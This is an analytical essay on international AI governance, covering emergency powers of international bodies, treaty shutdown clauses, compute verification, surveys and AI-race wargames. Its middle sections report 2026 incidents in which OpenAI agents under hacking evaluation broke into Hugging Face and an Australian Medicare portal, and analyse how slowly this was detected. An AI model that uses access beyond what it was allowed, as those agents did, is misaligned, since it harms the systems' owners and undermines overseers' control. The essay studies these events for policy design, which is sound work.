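### Whether international bodies give emergency powers back

The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen examined six cases from the UN Security Council, the European Union and the WHO in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019). In some, the emergency powers became permanent, which he calls a ratchet. In others, opponents forced the organisation to give up or restrict its powers, which he calls a rollback.

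The WHO's response to SARS led to a lasting expansion of its powers. In 2003 it advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Toronto and other places, and publicly criticised China for withholding information, although its rules gave it no such role. Its members then wrote similar powers into the International Health Regulations of 2005.

The Security Council's terrorism blacklist is an example of an emergency power that was later rolled back. After the attacks of September 2001, the Council greatly expanded a list of people whose assets every country had to freeze, and gave them no hearing. After protests and defeats in European courts, it created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review the cases and strengthened the role in 2011.

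Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that the outcome depended mainly on whether supporters or critics argued more convincingly about whether the powers were proportionate to the danger. This explained his cases better than the organisation's formal rules or the power of the states involved. But he studied only six cases, and it is hard to judge whose argument was more convincing without knowing who won.

His theory is still worrying for AI. An authority would probably keep much of its evidence secret, because publishing it could help attackers or spread dangerous methods. Critics would then struggle to show that a measure had gone too far, and the authority would find it easier to keep its powers.

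### The incidents of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 showed how hard it can be to find out that an AI system has caused harm. Both involved OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped them and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, unaware of its own role. On 19 July, OpenAI connected suspicious activity in its own systems to its tests. It learned that this activity was part of the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that the company had already done so.

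OpenAI (2026) said in a statement the next day that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI could have found the activity itself, but late.

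The other incident began earlier but came to light later. An agent researching Australian spending on medicines entered non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion during a review it began after the July attack. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

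| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Weekend of 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim discovers it | By 16 July | When OpenAI reports it |
| OpenAI discovers its own role | 19–20 July | During its review after the July attack |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns that OpenAI was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |
| Time from intrusion to telling the victim | About 9 days | 84 days |

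Some of the dates are uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts one more day of delay in the first incident. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the Medicare intrusion to 18 July, which would shorten that delay to 54 days, but other reports agree on June.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay. He said an investigation would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had sent its warning to a department's general email address. KBIA reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, 12 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays within the Australian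 government too.

Part of this would be easy to fix. The WHO's regulations require every country to have an office that the WHO can reach at any hour, and the nuclear conventions require countries to name a point of contact. Governments could do the same for AI without giving anyone new powers.

It would be harder to make companies investigate themselves properly. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared on 26 August with an analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Outside experts could therefore check OpenAI's account only for a week the company had chosen.

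OpenAI has since introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such incidents. One of its executives, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament and described further internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). These are the company's own rules, and it can change them.

### Emergency clauses in the AI proposals

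Hausenloy and colleagues wanted their common laboratory, MAGIC, to be able to abort a training run that showed signs of danger, but did not describe a procedure. Miotti later added shutdown infrastructure. Regulators would watch for danger, an alarm would alert MAGIC and national officials, and regulators would then halt training or withdraw a model from use.

They would also hold regular drills. In one example, officials would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Unlike a written plan, this would show how long a shutdown takes and whether officials could reach the right people. The regulators would raise the alarm when risk exceeded "an acceptable threshold", but Miotti does not say where that threshold would lie or when the shutdown would end.

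*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) left shutdowns to national governments. Each would develop and test its own shutdown plan, and leaders would share a hotline. Governments would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. A government with a dangerous project of its own would therefore be responsible for stopping it.

#### What the 24-hour rule covers

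The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website gives its 15-member executive council up to 24 hours to seek consensus on proposed changes before it votes. This is not a deadline for shutting down a dangerous system, and the draft does not say when the 24 hours begin. Ten members make a quorum and a majority of those voting is enough, so six countries could approve a change. No country has a veto.

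The treaty's director-general can act even sooner. If waiting would create a security risk, he or she can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip clusters that inspectors monitor, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The changes last 30 days unless the council approves them for longer. Such a change could make a training run illegal overnight, but it would not shut down a finished model.

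The treaty leaves more forceful action to individual countries. Under *Article XII* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, a country with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it, seize its chips or attack its data centre. It should try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in an emergency. It would have to explain its reasons publicly, and stop once the agency certified that the project had ended. The council would review the action only afterwards, when the data centre might already be destroyed. This lets countries act without waiting for a slow council, but they could also start a war over a mistaken report.

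#### Pausing a run, and the veto

The agreement by Scher and colleagues has the same 30-day rule but no 24-hour vote, because the United States and China must agree on every council decision. Unlike the other treaty's article on emergency changes, it lets its technical body directly order a pause in a training run if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour. The pause lasts until the body considers the run safe. However, either country can veto the body's decisions, so the United States could apparently protect an American company from a pause order.

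Disputes would also move slowly for an emergency. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement gives a country five days to answer an inquiry about a possible violation.

#### Christoph's emergency chapter

Christoph gives his UN organisation the widest emergency powers. Its executive council could order the shutdown of dangerous AGI systems, restrict computing power worldwide and require emergency repairs to software. A technical team would be on call at all times, and emergencies would have three levels, from local anomalies to threats to human survival.

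The chapter has two voting rules. Under one, the council's chair and at least two deputy chairs can approve action, and the full council reviews it within 48 hours. Under the other, two-thirds of the available members must approve it, and the full council reviews it within seven days. Christoph does not say when each rule applies. A government that disliked an order would probably claim that the council had used the wrong rule.

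He also sets no expiry date for emergency measures. The council would have to review them, but they would continue if it could not agree on what to do next. A safer rule would end them automatically unless the council voted to renew them.

| Design | Who declares an emergency | What they can order | Who carries it out | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, in Miotti's version | Regulators | A halt to training; withdrawal of a model | Developers and cloud companies, after regular drills | No rule |
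| Compute-cap treaty | Each government | Whatever its own plan provides | Each government | No rule |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | The director-general, or a country acting alone | Tighter limits; sabotage or attack | Governments | After 30 days for new limits; when the threat ends for attacks |
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body | A pause in training; tighter limits | Governments and developers | When the body considers the run safe; after 30 days for new limits |
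| Christoph | Three council officers, or two-thirds of available members | Shutdown; limits on computing power; software repairs | Governments and developers | No automatic end |

Two designs in which states share computing power would let some members act without anyone declaring an emergency. In Forethought's joint company, the founders would have access to shutdown switches. Under the strategy for pooling chips, perhaps 30% of the members could switch off the machines. This avoids delay at the second and third steps, but leaves nobody to judge whether there is an emergency.

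### The Hugging Face timeline under an international authority

If Scher and colleagues' agreement had been in force in July 2026, it would almost certainly have prohibited the models involved, so the incidents are a more useful test of bodies that would permit frontier systems under supervision.

A hypothetical body with a minimal mandate would deal only with catastrophe. It could pause training or tighten limits for 30 days, and the United States and China could veto its decisions. A hypothetical confederal body would have Christoph's emergency rules, responsibility for AI security in general and its own monitoring of large data centres. Both would require developers to report a serious incident within 24 hours of discovering it.

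Both bodies would have stalled waiting to be told of the attack. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due on 21 July, the same day it told the public. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on that September would have had the same problem, because a government cannot report an incident it does not know about.

Requiring victims to report attacks would have helped more. Hugging Face knew about the attack by 16 July, and either body could then have asked every large developer whether its agents were responsible. But if developers had five days to answer, as countries do under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the answers would again have been due on 21 July. The confederal body could have checked its own monitoring data sooner, but in data on chip use alone, the attack would probably have looked like an ordinary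 test. To recognize the attack, the body would have needed to see what the agents were doing, which OpenAI had missed on its own machines.

**Declaring an emergency.** The minimal body would probably have stalled again. Nobody died, and Hugging Face had already contained the attack, so American officials could have said that the attack was outside a mandate to prevent catastrophe. Chinese officials could have replied that agents escaping from a test were the kind of warning the body existed to act on. Either side could have blocked a decision. In the confederal body, the chair and two deputies could have declared a lower-level emergency within hours. Because of its wider remit, they would not have had to show that a catastrophe was near.

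**Ordering action.** The minimal body would have had the power to pause training, but OpenAI described the activity as an evaluation and might have argued that the power did not apply. The confederal body could have ordered a shutdown, because its power covers AGI and Christoph's threshold for AGI is so low that OpenAI's models would almost certainly have met it.

By 21 July there was little left to stop. OpenAI later said it had deactivated the unreleased model itself. If the company had refused, the confederal body could not have enforced its decision, because only the American government could have forced OpenAI to comply.

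An order could still have helped find other victims. Suppose either body had told OpenAI on 21 July to check all its agents' activity and notify every affected government within 30 days. If the company had managed this, Australia would have heard about the Medicare intrusion by 20 August, three weeks earlier than it did.

Measures that the minimal body adopted on 21 July would have expired on 20 August, six days before OpenAI and the outside analysts published their reports. Its members would have had to decide whether to extend the measures without those reports, and one veto would have ended them. The confederal body would have held its review by 23 or 28 July, depending on the voting rule, when even less was known, and its measures would have had no expiry date. Either body could have avoided the problem by requiring an independent report within 20 days and ending the measures after 30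 days unless members voted to renew them.

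## Technical studies: what an authority could check

An authority with a minimal mandate has to find out whether anyone is training a forbidden system. A confederal authority must also find out whether its members are secretly building systems outside the common project. A member that suspects the others of doing so has good reason to hold back its own best chips and engineers.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates how well governments could check each other's compliance with various agreements. It makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites and that algorithms will improve quickly.

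| What governments agree to do | Could they check it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

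Pooling does well on verification because members can usually see what a common institution does with their resources. Harack and colleagues mention the European Coal and Steel Community as an example. But members can see only what has been pooled. To learn what others have kept back, a confederal body would need the same checks on data centres as a minimal one, which governments cannot yet carry out.

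### Counting new chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to count because few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors in AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory they use. Inspectors could recognize today's AI chips by their large amounts of this memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors would also need access to China's growing chip industry.

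Governments already use export licences to control who may buy some of these chips, but no international body counts them. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The American-Soviet missile treaty of 1987 is a partial precedent. It let inspectors watch the exits of former missile plants for 13 years and weigh or sometimes x-ray large vehicles. Chips are harder to check this way, because nobody can tell from the outside what a chip does.

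### Locating and registering the rest

A factory count does not include chips that companies sold earlier. Scher and colleagues judge, without trial results, that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Outsiders already use satellite images to track the largest data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends these images as an independent check because permits and company announcements are not reliable enough alone. An image can show that a data centre exists and is growing, but not what its chips are computing.

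Under the 2025 agreement, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with locations and serial numbers, and to gather the chips into monitored facilities. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned.

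This paperwork needs no new technology. It would let the authority estimate how many chips were missing by subtracting the registered and destroyed chips from the number ever made. The estimate could be no more accurate than the old sales records.

### Confirming what a data centre is doing

The number of chips also limits how much training they can do:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second × share of time in useful work × seconds

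An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, or about 10^15 if it spends half its time on useful work. At the lower rate, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which the 2025 agreement requires approval, and about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. This is largely why Scher and colleagues let people keep 16 chips without monitoring.

A large data centre could pass either limit within hours, so inspectors there need to know what the chips are doing. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to submit all its code and data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the run used only techniques on an approved list, and could ask for copies of the model during training.

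The agreement sets a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that existed before it took effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the published models, and try only to prevent large modifications.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that chips declared for inference, which means running finished models, were not being used to train new ones. The agreement would let them measure power use, heat and network traffic. They could also require slower connections between chips, because training by current methods needs much more communication than inference does. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

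#### Recording and rerunning the work

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more precise method that uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The data centre would commit to a record of its work, and inspectors would rerun a random sample of that work on isolated computers. If the results matched, the record would show which chips had run which model, and when.

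Inspectors may need to rerun only a small sample of recorded tasks to find a forbidden training run. If one task in every thousand belonged to such a run, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95).

Engineers have built some parts of such a system, but nobody has shown that the whole thing works in a large data centre run by a rival government. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on a data centre's external connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Traffic between the chips inside is much heavier and harder to record.

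Rerunning a task also works best if the same input always gives exactly the same output, which AI software does not normally guarantee. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use software that does, and Thinking Machines puts the overhead at 5%. Regularly wiping the machines' memory, another proposed safeguard, is less developed. In a first test, the engineering firm Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe a single rack.

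#### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Governments and companies will not want a rival to read their code or their customers' data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. It would work in three steps:

1. While a computation runs, the system produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
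2. The owner later supplies the real data to the neutral data centre, which uses the string to confirm that nobody has changed them.
3. The neutral data centre tests whether the computation followed the rules. Only the result comes out.

The commitments could come from security features already built into some leading AI chips, or from new hardware in the network. Harack and colleagues think companies could develop and install equipment outside the chips with perhaps several months of focused work. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years, and a government would find it very hard to prove that they had no hidden purpose.

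Estimates of the total time needed vary. The table above allows five years for reliable checks on data centres, although Harack and colleagues also speak of "a few years". Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, assumes one to two years, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for secure controls on the chips themselves. Until these methods are ready, an authority could rely on people and cameras, but this would be more intrusive.

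Even a perfect record of computation would not show whether a model was dangerous. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to confirm that nobody is training a new model than to confirm that an existing one is not doing harmful work, such as helping to design its successor. This is a problem for any authority that permits frontier models and promises to supervise their use.

### Finding hidden sites

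Registers and network taps work only at sites the authority knows about. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* (AML stands for anti-money laundering) proposes combining public records of procurement, server imports, building permits, electricity use, water use and job advertisements to help intelligence agencies and whistleblowers find other sites. Each kind of record already exists in some countries, but an authority would still have to link them and learn how many false alarms they produce. Public records would also be much sparser in a closed country.

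For now, the authority could probably ignore phones and home computers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest training run spread over separate locations reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

Although finding a secret data centre would prove a violation, governments could never treat an unsuccessful search as proof that none existed. They would have to decide how much doubt to accept.

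#### The 98.5% estimate

Plan A's authors estimate that the United States and China could each be confident of having at least 98.5% of the other's chips at monitored sites. The figure, reported in *Introducing Plan A*, depends on several assumptions:

- the two governments can control the few companies that design and make AI chips;
- most existing chips are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide;
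- customer records lead investigators to nearly all the others;
- both governments let foreign auditors into their chip factories and data centres.

In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure for the second assumption. They say that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. They put the cost of the first monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion.

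The 98.5% figure is a forecast, since nobody has yet tried to trace all of a country's chips. Scott Alexander has recommended grants to groups developing the monitoring technology, so he is not a neutral judge of how soon it will be ready.

#### What the other 1.5% could train

If a country had 10 million chips, 1.5% would be 150,000. The table assumes that these are H100s, that they all work together, and that they do useful work half the time.

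| Training run | FLOP | Time on 150,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Under 2 hours |
| GPT-4, by Belfield's estimate | 2 × 10^25 | About a day and a half |
| Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny | 10^26 | About 8 days |
| Forethought's limit outside its joint project | 10^27 | About 11 weeks |

These times are the shortest possible. A single site with 150,000 chips would be easy to find, and the same chips spread across many small sites would work together less efficiently. But even at a tenth of the speed, they would pass the 10^24 limit within a day.

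Plan A still considers the missing chips tolerable, because it calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. One reader asked why it would take so long when, in the scenario, the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. An author replied that the hidden project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with about 200 million, roughly half of them doing AI research. Plan A also considers it very likely that other governments would detect a project that large, though with less confidence.

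The reply is reasonable for Plan A, in which legal projects keep advancing and stay far ahead of a hidden one. A confederal body with its own laboratory could rely on the same lead, but a minimal body enforcing a complete halt could not, because no legal project would be advancing. Under a halt, the number of missing chips matters more than their share, so 98.5% is probably not enough.

### Better algorithms

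The most serious objection to all these checks is that limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, no matter how closely inspectors watch large data centres.

Estimates of the speed differ. The threefold yearly improvement cited by Scher and colleagues comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their likely range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the improvement was about fourfold a year. The leading companies do not publish their own rates, so the current figure could be higher.

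| Yearly improvement | Years until a system that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs 10^24 | Years until it needs 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 4 times | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 | 5.5 |

The last column shows when a developer could train the system without even reporting it under the 2025 agreement. If the improvement is threefold and the monitoring technology takes five years, the 10^24 limit would have stopped serving its original purpose before the technology was ready.

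Besides the low limits and research ban, Scher and colleagues propose inspecting the permitted medium-sized runs to see how fast algorithms are still improving. The authority could then tighten the limits. The proposal would also ban research into more efficient AI chips, because a data centre that used less power would be easier to hide.

A ban on research is much harder to check than limits on data centres, because researchers can develop new ideas without large facilities that draw a lot of power. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring where former AI researchers work and stationing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Harack and colleagues consider checks on people useful and quick to set up, but too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

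Plan A accepts that the limits will decay and aims to finish within a decade or two. Until then, it would steer companies towards progress that comes from more computing power or from methods that work only at large scale. One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion put about 90% of algorithmic progress in that category. If so, a small hidden project would benefit much less than the table suggests. But because Plan A makes research open, the hidden project would also get any methods that work on fewer chips.

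The reader who raised the objection wanted to make it a crime to spread new AI methods, and wanted Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. One of Plan A's authors was open to stricter limits on publication but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if the laboratories found an extremely efficient method, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret. Inspectors could not rule this out by counting chips, so the agreement would hold only if each government was too afraid of the system to run it.

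## Surveys and simulated negotiations

A verifiable treaty would still need governments willing to sign and keep it. Researchers have used surveys to find out what voters might accept, and role-playing games to see how leaders might behave in a race to build advanced AI. American voters matter especially, because the United States can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

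### Support for a world government

The largest of these surveys asked about a world government, which is far more ambitious than an AI authority. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly split respondents into groups, described a different version of a world government to each group, and asked how strongly people supported or opposed it, with six possible answers and no neutral option.

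One group got no details about the government. Another read that it would be democratic, with people represented through elections or in other ways. A third read that it would have the right and the power to deal with global issues such as climate change, world poverty and international peace, while national governments would keep control of everything else. Other groups read combinations of these descriptions, and some 2021 versions gave the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global issue.

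| Version of the world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues, with the pandemic as the example | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues, with the pandemic as the example | 72% | 74% |

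With each country weighted equally, limiting a world government to global issues raised support by 18 percentage points when the proposal gave no other details, but by only 2 points when the government was described as democratic. People may want some assurance that a powerful body will not abuse its position, but not care much which kind. If so, a narrow remit would help an AI authority most when voters had no other reason to trust it.

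This is only a loose test of a minimal mandate, because a government responsible for peace, poverty and the climate would have a very broad remit. The wording also made two changes at once, naming popular causes and promising to leave other matters to national governments, so there is no way to tell which change people liked. The pandemic versions gave a more specific example but did no better on their own, though the comparison is rough because they ran in only ten countries.

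The United States was the only country where majorities opposed every version. Of the Americans who answered, 70% opposed a world government described without details, and 55% opposed the most popular version, a democratic one limited to global issues. Ghassim and Pauli divided 1,063 Americans among four versions, and 31% of them skipped the question, so each result depends on roughly 180 answers and has a margin of error of about 7 points. Americans may therefore have been evenly split on the most popular version. But if those who skipped the question are counted, only about 31% said they were in favour of that version.

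The name probably accounts for some of the opposition. Ghassim and Pauli note that other surveys found American majorities in favour of a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global problems. The Global Challenges Foundation, which commissioned several of those surveys, promotes stronger global governance and so had an interest in the result. Even so, an American politician could presumably defend an AI agency more easily than anything called a government.

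Support tended to be higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free and less powerful. Lower support in powerful countries would be a problem for an AI authority, which needs those countries most. However, the four traits overlap too much to separate their effects with only 17 countries, and China does not fit the pattern well. It scores highest on Ghassim and Pauli's measure of power, yet about 71% of Chinese respondents supported the democratic version limited to global issues. Only 6% supported it strongly, though, and the Chinese government is under less pressure than most to follow public opinion.

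### Designing a stronger United Nations

A 2019 survey comes closer to the choices treaty drafters have to make between particular voting rules and powers. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, used a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers developed to find out which product features matter to buyers. Respondents choose between invented alternatives whose features vary at random, and from thousands of these choices researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support for an alternative.

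In this case the product was the United Nations. The sample was 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, a summary by the three researchers, lists nine features that they varied:

- which bodies decide important matters;
- how countries appoint delegates;
- how many votes each country has;
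- who has a veto;
- whether democracies have special rights;
- what share of the votes a decision needs;
- how binding decisions are in different policy areas;
- how the UN enforces them;
- where its resources come from.

LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states* (2022) reports that respondents in six countries were mostly willing to give the UN more authority. Its decisions currently bind every member only on peace and security, and respondents favoured extending this to important economic and environmental questions. The least popular option in all six countries was to make decisions binding only on countries that voluntarily accepted them, which is roughly how most AI governance works today.

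Respondents also preferred a UN with a second chamber to one whose highest bodies are left entirely to national governments. They liked a directly elected chamber better than one made up of national parliamentarians. Few designs for an international AI authority offer voters anything similar, and the closest is Guerreschi's constituent assembly, which has rules for electing its members.

People were less willing to give up vetoes, and on average did not want to abolish them. Chinese, Russian and American respondents tended to support their own countries' privileged position, while respondents elsewhere disliked it. But both groups favoured giving vetoes to other major countries, according to Good Authority.

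These preferences conflict because a body with more vetoes would make fewer of the binding decisions that people say they want. If each country with a veto had a 10% chance of objecting to any proposal, independently of the others, 81% of proposals would survive with two such countries but only 48% with seven. The agreement by Scher and colleagues, which gives vetoes to the United States and China, might therefore be popular in those two countries but lead India and others to ask for the same right. A conjoint experiment can leave this conflict unnoticed because it measures the average appeal of each feature.

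Europeans seem more willing to be outvoted. De Vries, Hix and Sorace (2025), in *Reforming supranational institutions*, ran a conjoint experiment in 16 EU countries and found support for majority voting and stronger legal enforcement, whatever the policy. The respondents already lived under a common court and, in many areas, majority voting, so the result is better evidence about whether people would keep such powers than about whether they would accept them for the first time.

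### What people want from AI regulation

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment on AI with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including at least 2,000 in each country. They first asked respondents, "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Average support for regulation was well above the midpoint of the scale in every country, and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*).

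Each respondent then chose one proposal from each of nine pairs for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in whether they would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply at the national or the international level. Before each group of questions, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

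The aim of the rules mattered most. The gap between rules aimed at safety and rules aimed at innovation was 12 percentage points, about four times the gap between international and national rules. People chose international proposals only slightly more than half the time. An authority could probably win more votes by explaining what danger it prevents than by appealing to international cooperation.

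The small preference for international rules did not extend to the two leading AI powers:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa, United Kingdom | Safety | International |
| United States | Safety | No clear preference |
| China | Leaning towards safety, but not statistically significant | National |

The Chinese result is compatible with the 71% who supported a world government limited to global issues, because the two studies asked different questions. Ghassim and Pauli asked whether people liked an idea, while Lundgren and Tallberg made them choose between national and international rules. People can approve of an international body in general and still prefer their own government to regulate AI. A comparison with national regulation is more useful for predicting whether they would accept foreign inspectors,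 although Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not mention inspectors or any agency.

The preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for policing or the workplace. This is awkward for designs such as Trager and colleagues', which would leave military AI to individual states. Voters might find it strange for an international body to check a company's chatbot but have no authority over autonomous weapons. Governments have the opposite priority because they guard military secrets most closely.

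Respondents who saw AI as riskier, or its effects as less predictable, preferred safety more strongly. Opinion could therefore shift after a serious accident. Lundgren and Tallberg finished their survey more than six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so people might answer differently now.

Survey respondents also don't face the consequences of the policies they support. None of these respondents had to pay a levy, lose access to a better AI model or watch a rival country refuse to join, and none had heard months of advertising against the proposal. Researchers can attach small consequences to answers by asking people to sign a real petition or give away part of a prize. Such tests show whether people mean what they say, but not whether they would still support a treaty after a long political fight.

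### Playing out an AI race

Unlike survey respondents, players in a simulated negotiation have to give something up to get an agreement, and then live with the consequences for the rest of the game. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that could transform the world. Players gather researchers, data and computing power, make policy, spy on each other and negotiate.

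*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three senior facilitators learned from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist interviewed the facilitators to draw out patterns. The evidence is therefore the facilitators' recollection, and words such as "often" and "usually" reflect their impressions rather than measured frequencies.

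The games often began to go wrong in similar ways. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but frequently gave it low priority internally. Companies also usually sided with their own governments, which produced an American and a Chinese bloc. Stealing models or algorithms was among the most common moves. Governments reacted slowly, and the losing team often used military force to stop the winning team from deploying its system. Interrupting the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made the situation less stable.

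Players did reach international agreements, and good outcomes almost always required some coordination between rivals. But companies rarely cooperated until a government stepped in, by nationalising them in China or forming public-private partnerships in the United States. Agreements to slow down were also fragile. Players had trouble trusting each other and often deceived each other even after agreeing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues identify American elections as another source of instability, since a new president could drop the previous one's AI policy. An authority that depended on an annual American contribution would face the same risk.

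The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires a promise that each side will keep its autonomy and political values, whoever builds the most powerful AI. This is the most useful lesson for designing an authority. Over the years, the facilitators also became more accepting of a Chinese victory in the race, especially if such a promise protected Western countries.

This does not clearly favour either model. A minimal mandate would not interfere in each country's politics, but it would usually contain no promise about what the winner may do with its AI. A confederal arrangement could include such a promise, as Forethought's joint company does for countries that follow its rules, but it would also bring the rivals into a common institution with many more things to argue about. Adding a guarantee of autonomy to a narrow treaty might provide most of the benefit without a common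 laboratory.

#### How far the rules decide the result

The designers built Intelligence Rising partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks, and its starting conditions resemble a race. To take part, players have to accept that a race will happen and that advanced AI is dangerous, so the game can't show that either is true. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, but this is only weak evidence against Forethought's worry that one project will outrun everyone else, because the result depends heavily on how fast the rules let a leader advance.

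Players also bring their own views to their roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. People who have never worked in the Chinese government would presumably find it harder still to play Chinese leaders. The facilitators found China more consistent and rational than the United States in reducing risk. This may reflect a real difference between the two systems or how outsiders imagine Beijing.

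A game is better at revealing problems that a treaty's drafters have overlooked. If players repeatedly break an agreement by stealing a model, for example, the drafters should check what the text says about theft. Whether the players would behave exactly like real presidents matters little for this purpose.

### An experiment that would compare the two models

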